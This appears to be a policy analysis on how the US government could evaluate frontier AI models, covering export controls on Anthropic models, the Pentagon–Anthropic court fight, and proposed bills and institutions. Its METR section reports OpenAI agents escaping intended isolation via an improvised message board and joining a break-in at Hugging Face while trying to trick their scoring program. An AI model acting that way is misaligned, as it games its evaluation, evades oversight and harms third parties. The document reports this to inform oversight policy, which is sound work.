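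The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. President Trump's executive order earlier that month had set up only voluntary testing, so companies had little reason to expect to need approval.

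The government can evidently take a commercial model off the market within hours. But companies did most of the technical work in this case, since Amazon found the problem and Anthropic fixed it. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see why the order was necessary. Outsiders cannot easily check CAISI's opinion, because that same month officials told the center to pause its public reports.

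The government had also helped to test Fable's safeguards before release, so it had enough access, but it had no settled way to turn its testers' findings into a decision. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised one. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. A larger evaluator would not have supplied that process unless whoever issued the order had to ask for its judgement first.

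### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had already found it easier to punish an AI company than to get what it wanted from one. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the relationship broke down.

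In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. These were only contract terms, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the national interest, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem inconsistent, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump told every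 federal agency to stop using its products.

As Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, the Pentagon used two laws to label the company a risk. Anthropic challenged each in a different court, and the courts disagreed.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
| Decision | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, by 2–1 (September 25) |
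| Main reason | The Pentagon was retaliating for criticism | The Pentagon had good grounds to see a security risk |
| Next step | Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected an appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 |

Both decisions can stand for now. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the Pentagon considers the two designations "distinct agency actions". The appeals case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take up the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The prediction is reasonable,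 though three cases are limited evidence for it.

The judges differed over how far to trust the Pentagon's fears about a model that nobody fully understands. Rita Lin, the judge in California, noted that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum. The government had since conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether the government could trust Anthropic. The appeals court's majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

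If government scientists at a public laboratory had examined Claude closely, the courts would have had some independent evidence on whether Anthropic could sabotage it. That evidence probably would not have settled the matter, since no current test can rule out hidden behavior in a model, but it would have been better than a short memorandum from one side of a contract dispute.

The government's own evaluator seems to have lost an expert because of the dispute. *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, a Chinese-language news report by 张, cites a Washington Post report that the administration forced out Collin Burns, who led CAISI for a few days in April, for having worked at Anthropic. A public AI institution needs people who have worked at the leading companies, and a quarrel with one company can make those people politically unacceptable.

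### METR's six days at OpenAI

Two people from METR and a contractor from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how its agents had behaved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They used about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

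They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Around 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had an impossible hacking task and were looking for a way to trick the program that scored their work. These agents seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how that program worked.

Three outsiders made sense of a very complicated incident within a few weeks once OpenAI let them see the records, which is fairly good evidence that people outside the companies have the necessary expertise. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data each time, which made the findings much more reliable.

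But OpenAI controlled the terms. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, which left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in had gone and whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It relied heavily on one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the records, and some copies of that model had taken part in the incident. METR also admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. It stands by its conclusions, but an investigator that depends on being invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

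According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators need to be able to run every model involved, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data. A public body could have a legal right to do these things. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can demand evidence from a manufacturer even though it doesn't build airliners itself. For investigations like METR's, the government may find it harder to get access than to find capable people.

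### The Aerospace Corporation

The government also has a long-standing institution that judges private companies' products before any failure occurs. The Aerospace Corporation, an FFRDC, gives the Air Force, and now the Space Force, independent advice on rockets and satellites that companies build.

In 1954 the Air Force hired a company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to oversee the engineering of its long-range missiles, which gave it access to the designs of every firm that made the parts. Ramo-Wooldridge merged with a manufacturer in 1958, and other firms objected to showing their secrets to a competitor. A House committee recommended moving the work to a nonprofit. In June 1960 the Air Force set up the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation, which recruited many of Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers.

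Missile expertise began in private companies, as AI expertise has, and the government moved some of it into an independent institution. The Air Force could do this without owning the missile industry, because it needed only enough good engineers who were not selling rockets themselves.

The government's contracts with manufacturers include a standard clause that requires them to share technical data with the Aerospace Corporation's engineers and discuss it with them. The engineers cannot give the manufacturers orders, but they advise the officers who can. In return, Aerospace does not make hardware or compete with the companies whose secrets it sees.

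Before a military launch, Aerospace's staff make their own calculations, check the flight software and test records, and advise the commander on whether the rocket is ready. Three Titan IV missions in a row failed in 1998 and 1999, after the Air Force reduced its oversight of launches. An outside review recommended strengthening that oversight. This suggests the checks were worth having, although with so few launches, bad luck could be part of the explanation.

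The method can also work with a company that has other customers. SpaceX was already launching its Falcon 9 rocket for NASA and commercial satellite operators when it sought military contracts. It let the Air Force review the rocket for about two years before winning certification in 2015.

SpaceX had a strong reason to cooperate, because military launches are a large part of the market. Anthropic risked its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million over two years, to keep two restrictions. A contract clause could still give an evaluator some access to AI models, since most of the leading companies want to sell to the government. But a company that did not need government business could refuse, so a law covering every frontier model would be more reliable.

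Aerospace's engineers also have an easier question to answer, because it is soon clear whether a rocket has put its satellite into the right orbit. An AI model can be safe for most users and dangerous for a few, and its worst effects may appear months later. Rocket designs also change slowly enough for engineers to learn from earlier flights, while an AI company may replace its best model several times a year.

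The difference in funding is easier to fix. Aerospace's budget was $890 million in 2014, while the Commerce Department's AI testing center now gets $10 million a year. Aerospace's history suggests that the government can build serious expertise in a private technology, but that doing so would probably take more than the center's current budget.

### Taking over the companies

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose ending private control of the two companies, but only if investors abandon them. The government would then split each company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory, and local or regional public utilities would run the data centers. The models would be open, free of advertising and trained only on properly licensed data.

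The government could recruit AI companies' staff more easily after a financial collapse, because the shares that help to keep them there would be worth little. It might also get the companies' computers cheaply. But Schneier, a security expert, and Sanders, a data scientist, would bring pay into line with the civil service, giving up one of the best features of the national laboratories they want to copy, the freedom to pay more. Google and other surviving companies could then hire the best people within weeks.

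Congress would also have to agree every year to fund models that, by assumption, cost more to develop than customers would pay for them. It might decide that they were worth it, as it has with particle accelerators.

Taking over a healthy company would be harder still. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act might let the government control who gets computing power and compel companies to accept contracts. The government could then prevent anyone else from training frontier models, even if it didn't formally own a company. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this, particularly without approval from Congress or the courts.

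In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a leading AI company, doubts that any legal power would be enough. jhallard points out that much of what these companies know is unwritten and depends on particular people, many of them already rich, who can move to a competitor whenever they like. In a hypothetical scenario, the government makes Anthropic train a version of Claude without its objections to military work. A few senior researchers leave, the remaining teams slow down, investors grow nervous, and customers switch to better models. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

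The scenario is convincing about people leaving, because Anthropic's own founders left OpenAI over a disagreement about safety. The rest depends on a long chain of uncertain events. Anthropic released Fable and Mythos little more than three months after the Pentagon's threats, so a public fight with the government doesn't necessarily ruin an AI company. But the government never forced Anthropic to retrain Claude, which is what starts the trouble in the scenario.

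Jeremy Nighohossian of the Competitive Enterprise Institute raises a free-market objection in the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026). He argues that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished, that legislators would fight over where to put the data centers, and that whoever was in power could influence which sources the model relied on. The last point is perhaps the most troubling, since an administration that can tell an evaluator to stop publishing could also tell a public builder how its model should answer. These are good reasons not to put the government in charge of a general-purpose chatbot, but much weaker arguments against a public body that tests companies' models.

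The Cairo Review describes "soft nationalization" as the more likely outcome, in which the companies stay private but share more with the government and need its agreement for more decisions. The order against Fable fits this description. Under this arrangement, the government would need experts to tell it when to intervene, and a public evaluator could supply them.

Even under full public ownership, AI models would still need an evaluator independent of the project. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics thought it was too lenient with the industry it was trying to build up. In 1974 Congress split the agency and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government that owned the leading AI models would have the same conflict of interest.

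## Current proposals set against the evidence

Apart from Schneier and Sanders's plan, the main American proposals would leave AI models with the companies and have someone else check them. Their sponsors disagree about who that should be. The candidates include a new laboratory, an enlarged CAISI, private auditors, and federal staff working inside the companies. By September 2026, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Any that have not passed when this Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

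### A new laboratory at the Commerce Department

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has made the proposal that most resembles a national laboratory. It wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a National AI Laboratory as an FFRDC. The laboratory would develop better ways to measure AI models, look for security problems in them, help write international standards, and advise on export controls. It would mostly experiment on models that companies had already trained, because training a large one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

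The smaller of FAS's two options is a prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff. It might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about as much as the small cybersecurity FFRDC that Commerce already sponsors. The full version would be comparable in size to the Software Engineering Institute, a Defense Department FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University that has about 700 staff and $130 million a year.

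That comparison fits badly with the main argument for an FFRDC, which is that it can pay more than the government. The Software Engineering Institute spends about $186,000 per employee on everything, including buildings and computers, while an ordinary federal agency can pay a scientist $197,200 in salary alone. If the new laboratory spent half of its $130 million on researchers and paid them what AI companies pay new PhDs, it could afford about 165. It might still be an excellent laboratory, but it would be much smaller than the comparison suggests.

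Founding an FFRDC is also slow. Commerce would first have to show that no existing source could meet its need. FAS thinks Commerce could show this, because the Software Engineering Institute concentrates on defense and the cybersecurity center on security. The department would then have to publish at least three notices over 90 days, invite comments, and send its plan to the White House budget office for review. It would also need to choose a contractor to operate the center and sign an agreement of up to five years.

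FAS puts the usual time from first notice to full operation at 12 to 18 months, but one of its examples suggests that this is optimistic. Commerce announced the cybersecurity FFRDC on April 22, 2013, and awarded the contract to MITRE 17 months later, on September 24, 2014. MITRE still had to get the center running after that. If Commerce published a first notice for the AI laboratory in January 2027 and moved at the same speed, it would award the contract in June 2028, five months before a presidential election.

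The plan's hardest question is who would supervise the laboratory. A sponsor must have enough expertise to judge an FFRDC's work, and FAS would make CAISI the sponsor, though its budget is a thirteenth of the Software Engineering Institute's. CAISI's staff might struggle to challenge what the laboratory told them, a problem the Bell Report described in 1962. FAS recommends that Commerce strengthen CAISI at the same time and that the two bodies exchange staff often. This is a good answer if Congress funds both the laboratory and a stronger CAISI.

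Commerce also wants to promote American AI exports and would expect the laboratory to help. A bad test result for an American model could be awkward just before a big foreign sale. FAS argues that trustworthy tests make American products easier to sell. That is probably true over many years, but it may not persuade a commerce secretary who is trying to close a deal.

FAS cites the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which has landed several rovers on Mars, as evidence of what FFRDCs can do. But NASA chose and paid for those missions, and the laboratory built the Perseverance rover itself. The proposed AI laboratory would study systems that others built, with no right to look inside them, for a department that could ignore its reports. FAS acknowledges that some FFRDCs have suffered from micromanagement and mission creep, but it does not explain how the new one would manage without the conditions that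 helped the Jet Propulsion Laboratory succeed.

### Enlarging the existing center

FAS has also proposed turning CAISI into a National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security, with 80 to 150 technical staff. Setting it up would cost $155 million to $275 million, or 15 to 28 times CAISI's current yearly budget, and running it would cost another $67 million to $155 million a year. The $100 million amendment that Representative Obernolte withdrew in June would have covered the running costs of a center in the middle of that range.

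The center would need a very secure computer, cut off from outside networks and able to withstand attacks by foreign governments. Some tests require a full copy of a model's parameters, and anyone who stole them could run the model. Most of the difficulty is in protecting the computer, which could be small. FAS cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough. At $3 per chip-hour, the price assumed earlier for Solstice, running 512 chips all year would cost about $13 million.

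One serious objection is that keeping several companies' best models in one building would attract spies. FAS cites researchers who think no existing data center or AI company is secure enough. It proposes keeping only the most sensitive work on the isolated machine and doing the rest at DOE's laboratories. The center could start work before the building is ready, since the UK AI Security Institute has learned a lot from models that stayed on companies' own computers.

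The center's director would become the President's principal adviser on AI risks, with the authority to send warnings directly and to call emergency meetings of senior security officials. This would be much better than the informal reporting asked of CAISI officials, because everyone would know who was responsible for giving a warning. But FAS leaves the question of access for later, asking the White House to study whether the center needs subpoena power or a right to test models and then report to Congress.

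The plan includes unusually good checks on whether the center stays useful. Congress would authorize it for five years, GAO would review it after three, and the National Academies would separately assess its science. FAS also wants multiyear funding, though a later Congress could still cut it. FAS hoped the center would reach full capacity by early 2027, but that timetable has already slipped.

### Using the FFRDCs that already exist

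Another proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would avoid the wait for a new institution by using existing FFRDCs. The Defense Department would appoint them as outside assessors to check decisions by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) about models' cyber abilities under the June 2026 executive order. The proposal names four: MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, a MITRE security center, and a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Officials would still make the final decision.

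An extra assessor would take time and money, and companies give the government access for at most 30 days. FAS replies that the four already have secure buildings, technical staff and defense contracts. They are also hard to influence with money, because their agreements restrict outside work and they take no money from the developers they would assess.

Their independence from the government is more doubtful. All four have defense contracts, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the assessors and the official they were checking would work for the same department. Adding a DOE laboratory would help and bring in people who know about nuclear and biological weapons. But the order's tests cover only cyber abilities, and companies could still decline to take part.

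### A compulsory evaluator at the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up an evaluation program inside DOE and bar companies from releasing advanced models unless they took part. A company that broke the rule would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

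DOE is an attractive place for an AI evaluator because its weapons laboratories have experts whom a new agency could not quickly recruit. Those experts would still not know a company's model as well as they know their own weapons, although compulsory access to the model would help.

The department's other AI work is a bigger problem. DOE relies on AI companies for much of the Genesis Mission, so its evaluators could have to recommend against a model from a company that is supplying the department's next supercomputer. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict before Congress split it in 1974. Supporters could reply that Congress can keep the evaluators separate from Genesis from the start by giving them their own budget and head. If it did, the case for DOE would be fairly strong.

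The bill's prospects are less promising. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists a Hawley safety bill among three AI bills that had no timetable for a vote in September 2026.

### Bills that rely on private testers

Three newer proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and note that none would override stronger state laws. Two of them, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, would leave testing to independent organizations.

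Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the core of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would also have put CAISI into law. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later modifications, and places heavier duties on developers that spend more.

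A fixed threshold like 10²⁶ operations will not stay useful for long. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After two years, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ model with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and fall below the threshold. The regulator would need to be able to change the threshold without waiting for Congress.

The bill also concentrates on very large disasters. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The British institute's accident in July would have fallen far below either threshold. A tester that looked only for disasters on that scale might pay too little attention to the smaller failures that come before them.

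The dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws has already changed the bill. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Supporters such as cosponsor Scott Peters wanted uniform national standards in place of a patchwork across fifty states (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Trahan's November revision instead sets a federal minimum and adds a risk category for AI that improves itself, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, so it may have lost its main Republican supporter.

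Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. This Congress ends a month later. The bill is stricter than the FRONTIER Act because it would require companies to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) praised the idea of putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies and called for a law to require them.

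Approval before release works only if the regulator can keep up with releases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that the requirement in a similar blueprint would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. The British institute took three years to test about 30 models. If five companies each released four models a year, an American regulator would have 20 to judge in one year. It would have to delay some or approve them without examining them closely.

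Private organizations could do the testing instead. They can pay industry salaries, and several could work at once. But the Institute for Security and Technology observed that a private testing industry would have to start almost from nothing, and that with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent. The White House may create some demand for private testing sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

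Companies that choose and pay their own testers can shop around for lenient ones. The regulator could prevent this by assigning the testers and collecting the fees itself, which would keep the advantage of private salaries. The regulator would still need staff who could tell a good test from a poor one.

### Government staff inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act would place federal evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even within the company. This would fill a gap in the present voluntary system, in which the government may see a model only just before its release. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline on November 19 and then a discussion draft. Maloy described the plan as bringing in an "outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For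 Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the government would set safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed too dangerous. Developers would be liable if their models did unintended things to third parties. CAISI could limit how quickly a company's models improved and require people to oversee the work, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These rules could adapt as AI changes, so the act does better than the FRONTIER Act on continued usefulness.

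Hashim and colleagues consider delay the draft's biggest problem, because most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The draft partly addresses this by giving the secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. Some delay also has a practical reason. In its plan for an enlarged CAISI, FAS expected to be recruiting the technical staff between the twelfth and eighteenth months, so there might be nobody to do the work by an earlier deadline. Congress could still start with the company whose models worried officials most.

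DOE's site offices at the national laboratories are a useful precedent. Five offices the size of Argonne's would cost $22 million a year, more than twice CAISI's budget. AI evaluators would probably also earn more than site office staff and need expensive computers.

Those offices also show the risks of having evaluators spend every day at a company. The evaluators could burden it with constant inspections, as Livermore's site office did to the lab, come to see things its way, or hope for a job there. Moving them to a different company every couple of years would reduce the last two risks, but they would keep losing their detailed knowledge of the models.

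FAS's complaint about the NSA also partly applies to this draft. The government would write the standards and test models against them, with no outside expert to notice a mistake. The outline promises due process, but appeals would protect companies more than they would protect the public from a lenient evaluator. A second team of reviewers, like those at the weapons laboratories, would protect the public better.

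### An industry regulator modeled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body modeled on FINRA, the private organization that regulates US stockbrokers. FINRA's members fund it, so it does not need money from Congress each year and can set its own salaries. An AI version could therefore attract talent and keep its funding steady, the two hardest things for a small federal office.

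In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a broad coalition including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies urged Senate leaders to have the government set binding standards and require independent audits. They argued that technology companies had repeatedly shown they could not be allowed to write their own safety rules.

Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. If a company that emphasizes safety proposes weak rules, a committee of its competitors may not propose stronger ones.

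Defenders of the FINRA model can reply that brokers do not simply regulate themselves. The law requires most firms that deal with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA and must approve its rules. This is a good reply, but it means the AI version would need a federal agency with enough expertise to overrule it. The body Hassabis proposes could do much of a public evaluator's routine work but could not replace one.

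### A small institute modeled on RAND

Some questions about AI do not require testing a model. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes an independent institute to study how AI companies and governments behave and which rules change their behavior. Wallsten heads the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, but presents the proposal as a personal view. The institute would follow the example of RAND, whose researchers helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence in the 1950s.

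The institute would have about 14 resident scholars and cost $12 million a year. AI companies and foundations would give it a $250 million endowment that they could not take back, and they would get no board seats and no veto over research. The budget would take 4.8% of the endowment each year, which the institute could sustain if its investments do reasonably well. It comes to $857,000 per resident scholar, but that also covers a large visiting program. The funding would be steadier than under any other proposal here, but nobody has yet provided it.

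Wallsten thinks government bodies are too fragile for this work, but seems wrong to count the British institute's renaming as a failure like its American counterpart's. The British institute has kept its funding and its chair, and still publishes. Wallsten is more persuasive about universities. Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 even though outside donors had paid for much of its work.

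The institute would not have access to companies' models. Wallsten considers this an advantage because the institute would not depend on the companies' goodwill, and points out that the people who developed deterrence theory did not need enriched uranium. The argument is convincing for theories about competition between companies, but much less so for another of the institute's jobs, establishing the facts after an accident. METR's investigators could explain the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI let them see the records.

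Wallsten also considers whether AI is too diffuse a problem for any such institute, and argues that $12 million a year is a small price for finding out. Wallsten says the founders should change the design or give it up if the institute's research has not influenced any policy or company decision after five years. Few of the other proposals include such a clear test of failure.

The Air Force paid for most of RAND's early work, gave it secret information and wanted answers about real bombers and bases. Wallsten's scholars would be freer, but they would have no such client waiting for their conclusions. Wallsten admits that RAND made serious mistakes, especially over Vietnam, where its analysts expected people to behave more rationally than they did. The proposal is at least cheap, whereas the most detailed European plan for a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near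 Geneva, has a budget of €35 billion and 3,000 staff.

### The proposals compared

In this table, "yearly vote" means Congress would have to provide money every year. The entries for the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts assume companies would pay the private testers.

| | Talent | Steady money | Independence | Access to models | Continued usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Laboratory | No federal pay cap, but a thin budget | Yearly vote | Sponsor promotes AI exports | Voluntary | Can propose its own research |
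| Enlarged CAISI | Federal pay caps | Multi-year, if Congress agrees | Direct line to the President | Voluntary at first | GAO review after three years |
| Existing FFRDCs as assessors | Already employed | Existing contracts | From companies, less so from the NSA | Voluntary, up to 30 days | Covers only cyber abilities |
| Hawley–Blumenthal program | Weapons laboratories' experts | Yearly vote | DOE is also the companies' partner | Compulsory | Ends after seven years unless renewed |
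| FRONTIER Act | Industry pay for testers | Fees, plus yearly vote for regulator | Depends on who picks the tester | Compulsory | Computing threshold will age |
| MONITOR Act | Industry pay for testers | Fees, plus yearly vote for regulator | Depends on who picks the tester | Compulsory before release | Fails if reviews fall behind |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal pay caps, unless lifted | Yearly vote | Staff may grow close to companies | Compulsory, even before internal use | Can change limits as AI changes |
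| Hassabis's industry body | Industry pay | Members' fees | Weak without a federal overseer | Good if membership is compulsory | Members may resist new rules |
| Wallsten's institute | Well funded for 14 scholars | Endowment, not yet raised | Strong | None | Founders change or close it if nobody uses its work |
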